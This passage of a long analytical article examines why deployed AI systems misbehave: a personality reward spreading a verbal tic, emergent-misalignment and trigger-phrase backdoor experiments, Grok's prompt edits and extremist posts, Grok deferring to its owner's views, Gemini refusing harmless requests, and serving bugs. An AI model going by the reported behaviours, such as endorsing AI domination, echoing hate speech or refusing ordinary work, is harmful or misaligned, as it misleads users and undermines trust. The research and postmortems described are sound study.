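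The fall in GPT-5.4's mentions after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March is even weaker evidence about the training. Nerdy produced two-thirds of the mentions, so retiring it should have removed most of those even if the model hadn't changed.

| Link in OpenAI's account | What OpenAI published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Creature words became more common | Rises of 175% and 52% after GPT-5.1 | Measured |
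| Nerdy produced most of them | 2.5% of responses, 66.7% of goblin mentions | Measured |
| The Nerdy reward favoured answers containing them | Higher scores in 76.2% of audited datasets | Measured, but the answers may have differed in other ways |
| The reward caused the rise under the Nerdy prompt | Mentions rose during training | Inferred |
| The habit transferred to other prompts | Nearly equal proportional rises | Inferred |
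| Reused answers passed it to GPT-5.5 | Many examples in the fine-tuning data | Inferred |

OpenAI names the Nerdy reward as a cause but reports no training run in which it removed only that reward. Its evidence is still much stronger than what it published for blaming the thumbs reward in GPT-4o.

Outsiders could confirm the trend in creature words but not its cause. Chatbot Arena plotted these words across successive GPT models, with no instruction on its side to suppress them, and reported the same trend. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from just before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena's result and then describes an hour of failed attempts to reproduce it. It reports asking five GPT models, ten times each, what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. With no system prompt, goblins came up in two of the 50 answers, neither from GPT-5.5. The post treats this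 as evidence against a training artefact.

The test was too small to show that. If GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in 1% of its answers, a set of ten answers would mention none about 90% of the time. The questions were also short and direct, whereas users mostly encountered goblins as metaphors in conversations about other topics.

### Whether the fix worked

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added the instruction to Codex as a patch and published a command for users who wanted to remove it. PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid solution" and doubted that OpenAI had addressed the root cause. The label is fair, but the doubt overlooks the changes to training, which could only help later models.

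No published measurement shows whether the goblins have disappeared. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed the public evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest models. OpenAI's September note on the writing of GPT-6 Sol and Luna gives goals and before-and-after examples but no rate for any tic. The complaints the reviewers collected about GPT-6 Astra concern dense wording and repetition and don't mention creatures, which is weak evidence that the goblins are gone.

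Wu and colleagues propose measuring both the share of responses that contain a pattern and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary. If 12 of 1,000 answers mention goblins and nine of those are about folklore, the rates are 1.2% and 0.3%, and only the lower figure represents a tic. OpenAI made the same distinction informally when it decided that the model's mentions of frogs were not a tic.

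Even a rate of zero would leave the cause uncertain, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together. The filter also removes particular words, so if a reward for another personality favours a different phrase, that phrase could spread in the same way, and OpenAI would have to notice it before filtering it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Goblins are a mild example of a wider problem: training a model on one narrow behaviour can change how it behaves elsewhere. The closest parallel to ChatGPT's personalities is an experiment, summarised by Wu and colleagues, in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks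 did not fall.

The best-known version is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley, Tan and colleagues described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans, and sometimes gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

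Training on secure code did not produce the misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user's request explained that it was for a security class. The apparent intention behind the answer therefore seems to matter more than the code itself. Because the experiments reproduced the misalignment and included these controls, they show that the training data caused it.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code when a trigger phrase was present and secure code when it was absent. The model was misaligned almost exclusively when the trigger was present, so a model can learn to confine a behaviour to one setting. Its training data included examples of the right behaviour outside that setting, which may explain the difference from OpenAI's case. OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but it describes nothing in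 training that discouraged goblins elsewhere. If that is why the goblins spread, a developer that trains a personality should also penalise its mannerisms where they don't belong. Nobody has published a test of this on a personality reward.

#### What changes inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the internal change behind emergent misalignment. They found the effect in models fine-tuned on several kinds of bad advice, and in reasoning models whose reinforcement learning had rewarded wrong answers. To compare models before and after the training, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. One feature, which responds strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters in ordinary text, had become more active. Adding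 it to a normal model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced the misalignment. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

On this account, the model could already play a character who writes sabotaged code and holds unpleasant opinions. Training on the code made that character more prominent, so the model began to express the opinions too. The shift resembles a model's movement toward the role-played characters at the far end of the Assistant Axis, except that training causes it rather than a conversation.

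Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide further evidence that the outcome depends partly on the model's state before the narrow fine-tuning. Its activations on the evaluation questions beforehand could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions for the training prompts and the unrelated evaluation prompts, with moderate to high overlap, which helps explain how narrow training affects answers outside its subject. The researchers tried different learning schedules but found no strong case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general.

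Steering a model's activations can also partly reverse misalignment caused by fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.3 70B whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial data, while its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Pushing its activations towards honesty, along a direction computed from the original model, raised the honesty score to 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the method, but lowered the rate of misaligned answers only to 24.2% or 20.8%.

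#### Predicting the change from the data

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues working with Anthropic, offered developers a method for predicting what a dataset will do to a model before training on it. They started with a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, and had another AI model write system prompts that encouraged or discouraged it. They then subtracted the average activations for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it, which gave a direction *v* for that trait. In two small open models, the further fine-tuning moved a model along *v*, the more of the trait it tended to display, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

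To make a forecast before any training, the researchers compared each example answer with the answer the model would have written itself. If *a*ᵢ is the average activation for the training answer to prompt *i*, and *b*ᵢ the average for the model's own answer, then for *N* examples the predicted push is

Δ = (1/*N*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · *v*

Suppose the training answers average 4 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answers average 1. Then Δ is 3, and training should make the model more sycophantic. If the model's answers are already as sycophantic as the data, Δ is 0 and training should change its sycophancy little. The method can also score single examples, so a developer can remove the worst ones before training.

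The forecast worked for datasets that nobody designed to teach the trait, including ones with flawed answers to medical and maths questions. Together with the earlier experiments, this result shows that emergent misalignment is a general mechanism. Researchers can produce the effect on demand in models from several developers, they know some of the conditions that prevent it, and they can partly predict its strength. They are worse at predicting which questions will get a bad answer, and even strongly affected models answer many questions normally.

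These results make it more plausible that a reward for one personality changed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in general, but they don't show that the same process spread the goblins. Higher scores for a few words across settings would also explain the spread, without any change in the models' character, and OpenAI has published no activations that could distinguish these explanations. Persona vectors would probably not have caught the problem in advance, because a developer has to name a trait before computing its direction, and OpenAI had little reason to look for goblins before November 2025. Developers can compare a model's features before and after training without naming a trait first, but someone still has to decide that an increase in gremlin-related features is worth investigating.

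## Instructions and retrieved text: Gemini's images and Grok's extremist posts

Training had changed OpenAI's models themselves, so they kept mentioning goblins outside the personality that OpenAI blamed. A developer can also change a chatbot's behaviour without training it, by changing the text the model reads before it answers. A fault introduced this way can reach every user within minutes, and the developer can usually remove it just as fast.

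The model gives a possible reply *y* the probability

P(*y* | *s*, *r*, *u*; *θ*)

where *θ* stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), *s* is the system prompt, *r* is any text the product retrieves, such as posts or search results, and *u* is the user's message. Training changes *θ*. Editing the system prompt leaves *θ* alone but shifts the probabilities in every conversation at once, and deleting the edit restores them. The retrieved text is different for each question, and strangers write most of it.

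*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of a large collection of system prompts, calls them the main control that product teams have over a model, though companies rarely publish them. Most of the text in the leaked prompts it examined covers how the product should operate, and much less covers values or what to refuse.

### Gemini's images

In early February 2024 Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Three weeks later it switched off images of people because some were offensive or historically false. In Google's postmortem, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests.

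Suppose a product silently adds "of varied ethnicity and sex" to every request for a picture of people. This produces sensible variety when a user asks for football players, but the same words produce a false picture when a user asks for the men who signed the American Declaration of Independence.

Raghavan didn't explain what he meant by tuning. Google may have given the chatbot a standing instruction, had it rewrite users' requests before passing them to Imagen 2 (Google's image model), or trained one of the models further. An engineer could narrow down the cause by sending the same request straight to Imagen 2. If the forced variety disappeared, the fault lay in the chatbot or the instructions around it. If it remained, Google had probably trained it into Imagen 2.

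He stressed that the Gemini app is separate from Google's underlying models, which hints at a fault in the product's settings. But he also wrote that "the model" grew more cautious over time. A fixed model with a fixed instruction would not do that by itself, so Google must have changed something after the launch, or users must have started asking for different things.

Google named two causes, but Raghavan gave no figures for how often Gemini had falsified historical scenes, with or without the tuning. As a patch, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature was switched back on.

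### Grok's unauthorised edits

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it privately, or tag the @grok account on Musk's social network X and get a public reply. In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's system prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed this and blamed an employee who had added the line without asking anyone. xAI removed it. Users could see the edit because xAI deliberately left its prompts visible to them.

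On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked Grok to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide* quotes xAI's explanation that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not publish the wording or name the person.

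Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* reports that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to recite a version of the instruction, which told it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real even when the question was about something else. Tufekci warned that Grok might have made this up. It had access to X posts accusing xAI of such an edit, and language models asked for their secret instructions often write something plausible.

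Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, also doubted the wording Grok recited. He guessed that xAI had given its instruction to a second program, which searches the web and X and writes a "Post Analysis" that Grok reads before it replies. In that case, Grok's own system prompt would not contain the instruction. xAI later attributed the problem to the response bot's prompt, which is a simpler explanation.

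There is good evidence that some kind of instruction caused the May replies. They started on the day of the edit, appeared even in conversations about baseball, and ended within hours, which is hard to explain by the model's training or by what users wrote. But outsiders have only xAI's statement as evidence that one employee made a single edit.

When asked how many Jews Hitler had killed, Grok also expressed doubt about the accepted figure of six million. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible, while *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that the company did blame it. If xAI was right, either the edit covered more than South Africa, or telling the model to accept one extremist claim made it more receptive to others. xAI published nothing that would show which explanation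 is correct.

xAI promised to stop employees changing the prompt without review, to monitor Grok constantly and to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

### The posts of 8 July 2025

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI added two lines to the published prompt, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

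On 8 July the @grok account praised Hitler, commented on Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein 3D. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims the same day. That evening xAI suspended Grok's written replies.

xAI published its postmortem late on 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to "an upstream code path" had brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that xAI had retired. They stayed active for 16 hours. xAI wrote that it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the responsible lines, and it named three:

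- Grok tells it like it is and is not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- Grok should reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already contains.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put being engaging above its values and reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

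The account is plausible because Grok reads the thread it is replying to. An instruction to reflect the thread's tone is harmless when users are discussing gardening, but when they are trading slurs, following it means joining in. Tay's echoing was similar, except that users had to ask for it. Two of the three lines are also ordinary style advice, so a reviewer checking the prompt for political content would probably have approved them.

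Matching the tone doesn't explain every reply. Maginative (2025) describes a user who asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot. Grok answered with a remark about the person's surname, and later, in reply to a leading question, named Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate." Engadget reported that in some cases Grok produced Nazi references without any prompting. But the blogger thezvi pointed out in *No, Grok, No* that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a reply that looks spontaneous in a screenshot may have been prompted.

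In thezvi's account, Grok first gave replies about Jewish executives running Hollywood and praised Hitler later. If any of the Hollywood replies date from before 11 p.m. on 7 July, the code update cannot have caused them, and the most likely cause is the set of changes xAI made over the holiday weekend. Thezvi quotes a user who noticed that these changes also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about posts on X and web search results.

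### Whether the model was to blame

xAI's postmortem described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", in the words that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. This could mean only that the update did not touch the model's weights. There is some support for that. According to thezvi, all reports at the time were that the private version of Grok behaved normally and only the public account went wrong. If both versions used the same model, the difference must have come from the instructions and the posts around it.

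The phrase could also mean that any model would have behaved this way under those instructions, which is a much stronger claim. Suppose an instruction multiplies the odds of an extremist reply by 50. A model that would otherwise produce one such reply in a million would produce about 50 in a million, and a model that would otherwise produce one in a thousand would produce about 48 in a thousand. The instruction has the same effect on the odds in both cases, but only the second model would produce enough extremist replies to cause a scandal. Real models would probably also differ in how strongly they react to the instruction.

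Musk's remarks are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim. On 12 July, within about a day of the postmortem, he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to steer Grok between left-wing views and "mechahitler". He said he had spent several hours trying to do so with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the pretrained model underneath. He hoped the next foundation model would be better. Musk was describing the limits of prompting and did not say that the model had caused the posts of 8 July. Still, if hours of changing the prompt could not keep Grok away from both extremes, its behavior depends on the model as well as the prompt.

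The Grok account had already suggested on 8 July that training may have been part of the problem, when it posted that xAI would "update the model where training could be improved". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the posts didn't surprise him, because developers first train these models on unfiltered text from the internet. He thought the changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce that material.

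thezvi went further. He was very confident that the published line about politically incorrect claims would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and he presumed that xAI had also fine-tuned Grok, perhaps setting off something like emergent misalignment. Nobody has published evidence of such training, and his confidence about the other chatbots comes from experience with them and not from a test.

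The prompts xAI published on GitHub should have helped outsiders judge what went wrong, but they were incomplete. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the "tell it like it is" line appears nowhere in their history. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and nothing ensured that it matched the prompts Grok was using. People who consulted it on 8 July saw only the line about politically incorrect claims and blamed that.

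xAI itself may have had doubts about how much that line mattered. It had deleted it from the prompt for Grok 3, apparently because of the Hitler posts, but on 11 July Willison found a version of it in the prompt of the new Grok 4, with the condition that such claims be well substantiated.

### Testing the instructions

An investigator could easily test whether the three lines were enough to cause the extremist replies. There are eight possible combinations of the lines, from none to all three, and testing each one requires only editing text, whereas testing OpenAI's April 2025 update would require retraining. The investigator could save a few hundred of the original threads, some hostile and some polite, run each many times with each of the eight prompts, and count the extremist replies. Repeating this with other companies' models would test the stronger claim that the failure was independent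 of the underlying model.

xAI says that it did experiments of this kind, but it published neither the rates nor the threads. Outsiders now know the three lines and could try them on Grok or any other model, though without the rest of the instructions that @grok was reading at the time. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The three lines are therefore a named cause, even if xAI has a reproduced one in its files.

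The New York Times ran the nearest thing to an experiment. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through xAI's interface for programmers, repeating them with the system prompts that xAI had used at various times. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by 11 July the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

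If the reporters used one model throughout, only the instructions differed, so they reproduced an effect of xAI's prompts on Grok's politics. The shift to the left suggests that xAI had poor control over that effect. But answers to calm survey questions are weak evidence of how Grok behaves in an abusive thread, and xAI had left at least one of the three lines out of the prompts it published.

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, also experimented with a real Grok prompt, in order to test a way for outsiders to detect an unannounced change. Their method, which they adapted from earlier work by Levin and others, has four steps:

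1. Ask the chatbot a fixed set of open-ended questions several times each, and ask them all again at a later date.
2. Use a second model to turn every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the lists for each date.
3. Measure how similar the two averages are.
4. For each question, shuffle the answers at random between the two dates, measure the similarity again, and repeat this many times.

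If the chatbot hasn't changed, the real dates should look like any other shuffle. If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles make the two groups as different as the real dates do, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance is about 0.012. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the method reports a change.

Kröger and Barkett tested the method on Grok 4's published prompt and a version they had given an ideological slant. It detected all 37 slanted cases and raised no false alarms in the 13 where the prompt was unchanged. In another experiment, they told models to believe a political conspiracy theory but not mention it, then asked only general political questions. With GPT-4o, the method detected all 62 biased prompts and wrongly flagged 1 of the 38 unchanged ones.

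These results confirm that a few added words can shift a model's answers across many subjects, including in Grok 4. Kröger and Barkett did not test the July lines, so the results don't show what effect those lines had. The method also detects shifts in any direction, whether or not they are harmful. Someone who used it on @grok every day at the 0.05 threshold could expect about 18 false alarms a year, a problem that Kröger and Barkett acknowledge. But if outsiders had run it every few hours, they could have estimated for themselves when Grok changed in July, instead of relying on xAI's estimate.

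### Grok reads about itself

xAI released Grok 4 a day after the Hitler posts, and users soon found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, saw this on his first attempt. He asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and allowed it one word. Its visible reasoning noted that it had no personal opinions, after which it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

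The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reported that Grok ran the same kind of search for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not for one about the best type of mango. When Willison asked who "one" should support instead of who "you" support, Grok ignored the one-word limit, ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. For another user, Grok searched for its own past statements and chose "Palestine".

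Willison read Grok's system prompt and the instructions for its search tool and found no mention of Musk in either. He guessed that the model used Musk's opinions as a guide for its answers because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. In this case the model's weights clearly mattered, because the model had no instruction to behave this way.

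xAI disclosed another problem at the same time. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet, and at least some of those searches found the viral joke that its name was MechaHitler. One week's failure had become the next week's source material. If later chatbots did absorb Sydney's character through their training data, that took months or years. A chatbot with a search tool can pick up the same kind of material in days, with no change to its weights.

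The mechanism should affect any chatbot that looks itself up after a well-publicised failure. A developer could test for it by asking the chatbot its surname twice, once with the joke in the search results and once with those pages blocked. xAI has published no such comparison, although its account is plausible.

xAI responded by adding text to the prompts. One line said that Grok's answers must come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of earlier versions, Musk or xAI. Willison (2025) also found a line telling it not to trust other people's descriptions of it on the web or X, and to avoid searching there when someone asked about its identity. xAI later extended that line with the words "even when asked", presumably because the first wording had left a gap.

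### Whether the fixes carried over

Each of xAI's fixes addressed the immediate cause of the previous failure. After the February failure, it deleted the line. After the one in May, it promised to review changes to the prompt, but the July failure came from a code update that reactivated old instructions. *Configuration, Not Conscience* argues for maintaining prompts as carefully as software and tries to measure what it calls "rot risk". Retired instructions that a program can still load are a good example of this risk.

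In July a congressional task force on antisemitism wrote to xAI to ask which checks it had put in place after May, and whether its evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The postmortem describes how xAI investigated after the posts appeared, but doesn't describe any test it ran before the update.

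Removing the deprecated code did not protect Grok from extremist text in general. Within days such text was reaching it through search results, and xAI needed another patch. A general fix would have to stop the model from taking its character from anything it reads, including threads, web pages and reports from other programs. Instructing the model not to do this is only a partial solution, because the instruction is more text in the same context, which is the weakness David C described in prompt injection.

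xAI also continued to write instructions that call for extreme views. Some time after the July posts, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several characters, including one that tells the model it is a "crazy conspiracist" who spends a lot of time on 4chan. When this character talks about a secret global cabal, it is following its instructions, so it isn't evidence that the July fault returned. The prompt affects only conversations with that character. If xAI ever used those conversations as training examples, however, the manner could spread into the model's other replies, as OpenAI believes the goblins did.

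## Errors in the code around the model: serving bugs and driving software

xAI blamed Grok's July 2025 posts on a code update, but that update did its damage by loading old instructions for the model to read. Ordinary software can also fail by garbling what a model produces or by acting on it wrongly. People wrote this software, so other people can read it, run it again and change one line at a time. Engineers and crash investigators have therefore traced some of these failures far more closely than anyone has traced Sydney's threats or GPT-4o's flattery.

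### How software picks the next word

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each identified by a number. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token it knows, and the serving code (the software that runs a trained model for its users) picks one at random according to those probabilities. The code adds that token to the text, and the model calculates the next set of probabilities.

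Suppose a model is continuing "The capital of France is". It gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "a" 0.06 and "located" 0.03, and the remaining 0.01 is spread over thousands of unsuitable tokens. The code would still draw one of those about once in every 100 steps like this one, so most developers exclude them. In *top-p sampling*, the code adds up the probabilities, starting with the most probable token, and stops when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, it keeps the first three tokens and draws from those. An operation called *top-k* speeds this up by finding the *k* most probable tokens without sorting the whole list. Developers can also set the *temperature*, which controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the code should always take the most probable token.

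### ChatGPT's nonsense answers, 2024

On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT started giving nonsensical answers, and users posted screenshots, as Gizmodo reported. OpenAI fixed this by the next day. Its postmortem, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), is only a few sentences long. It attributes the failure to an optimisation that introduced a bug into the step that chooses the token numbers. The *inference kernels*, small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), gave wrong results on certain GPU configurations.

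A small error at this step can ruin a sentence because token numbers are only labels, and neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated words. If "garden" is number 4,021 and "tariff" is 4,022, an error of one replaces "garden" with "tariff", and the model then has to continue from the wrong word. OpenAI's statement that the model chose "slightly wrong numbers" fits this explanation. The kernels could also have miscalculated the probabilities, so that the code selected tokens correctly but from the wrong probabilities.

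OpenAI marked the problem as identified seven minutes after announcing its investigation, so it probably suspected the recent change almost at once. But it published no code, no share of users affected and no description of the fix. The kernels are a named cause, though more specific than most. If OpenAI was right, the nonsense should have appeared only in answers generated on the affected configurations, which OpenAI could check in its server logs.

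### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs, 2025

In early August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic blamed three bugs and denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own optimisations, so the same model can behave well on one chip and badly on another.

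| Bug | What set it off | What it did | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | A routing error from 5 August, which a load-balancing change on 29 August made worse | Sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | A faulty configuration of TPU servers on 25 August | Gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't fit, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Not published |
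| Top-k error | New sampling code, deployed on 25 or 26 August | Could remove the most probable token from the choices | Not published |

The misrouting affected some people much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as the first. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Others saw nothing unusual, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic found and corrected the routing error, but doesn't explain why servers set up for long inputs gave worse answers to short ones.

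#### Two errors, one hiding the other

The history of the top-k bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should always pick that token. Engineers added a workaround. The following August they traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, ran some operations in 32 bits for speed.

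For example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010, which the 16-bit format that Anthropic uses rounds to about 0.4004. If one step records the highest probability as 0.4010, and the next step uses rounded values but keeps only tokens that reach 0.4010, it drops the most likely token.

Engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a second error, in an approximate version of top-k that Anthropic used for speed. This version was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). In the example above, if "Paris" were dropped, the code would pick "a" or "located".

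The error was hard to pin down because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers nevertheless isolated the cause and reproduced it in a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors.

Anthropic was less able to establish which models the bug had affected. It confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3 it had only user reports compatible with the bug. It couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 after an extensive investigation, but rolled back the code there as a precaution. The other two bugs had also affected Sonnet 4, so some complaints about it may have been unrelated to the top-k bug.

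Anthropic switched to an exact version of top-k after finding that it no longer slowed the service much. It was also working with the compiler's engineers on a fix, which would help anyone else who uses the same operation.

#### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial on a small group of users. Claude often recovers from a single wrong word, so the benchmarks didn't register the damage that users noticed. Rare faults are also hard to see in a score. A fault in 0.8% of requests would affect about eight answers in a benchmark of 1,000 questions, lowering the score by at most about 0.8 points. The score of a model that gets 80% right will typically move by more than a point between runs by chance.

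Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody connected them with the load-balancing change made that day, because it looked routine. Anthropic said it would use more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the live service.

### Claude Code's decline, 2026

Seven months later Anthropic explained another decline, this time in Claude Code and two related products. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traced the decline to three separate changes, which had affected different users on different dates.

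The first was deliberate. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, because long pauses had made the program look frozen. Users said the program now seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

The second was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the code kept clearing it on every later turn of the session. Claude had less and less record of its reasons as it worked, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also led to separate complaints that usage allowances were running out too quickly, because the deletions stopped the system from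 reusing text it had already processed.

Code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product all failed to catch this bug. It happened only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it inside the company. Anthropic later had two of its own models review the faulty code, with enough surrounding code to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

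The third change, made on 16 April, was a line in the system prompt that told the model to keep its remarks between actions to 25 words or fewer, and its final answers to 100 or fewer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. When users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

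xAI says it ran this kind of experiment on Grok's instructions, but only Anthropic published a result. Anthropic didn't name the test or say how much the scores normally vary, but the drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. It also wrote that the line did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the line contributed to the decline but may not have been enough to cause it alone.

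The promises from 2025 didn't prevent this second episode, and Anthropic's tests again failed to reproduce the reported problems at first. This time its servers were working correctly, and the faults were in the product that builds the requests. Anthropic then promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

The same problem is more dangerous in driving software, which uses learned models to recognise objects and ordinary code to decide how the car should respond.

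On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct what the system had registered moment by moment, and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

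| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
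| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected her with time to react and kept tracking her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Two positions a second apart are enough to show that something is crossing the road, but after each change the system had only her current position.

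Besides losing track of an object's history, the code made assumptions about its goal based on its type. It expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane and assigned no goal to unknown objects. Even when the system had a little history for the woman, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it expected her to travel along the next lane. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could have predicted that she would cross if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian.

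#### The delayed braking

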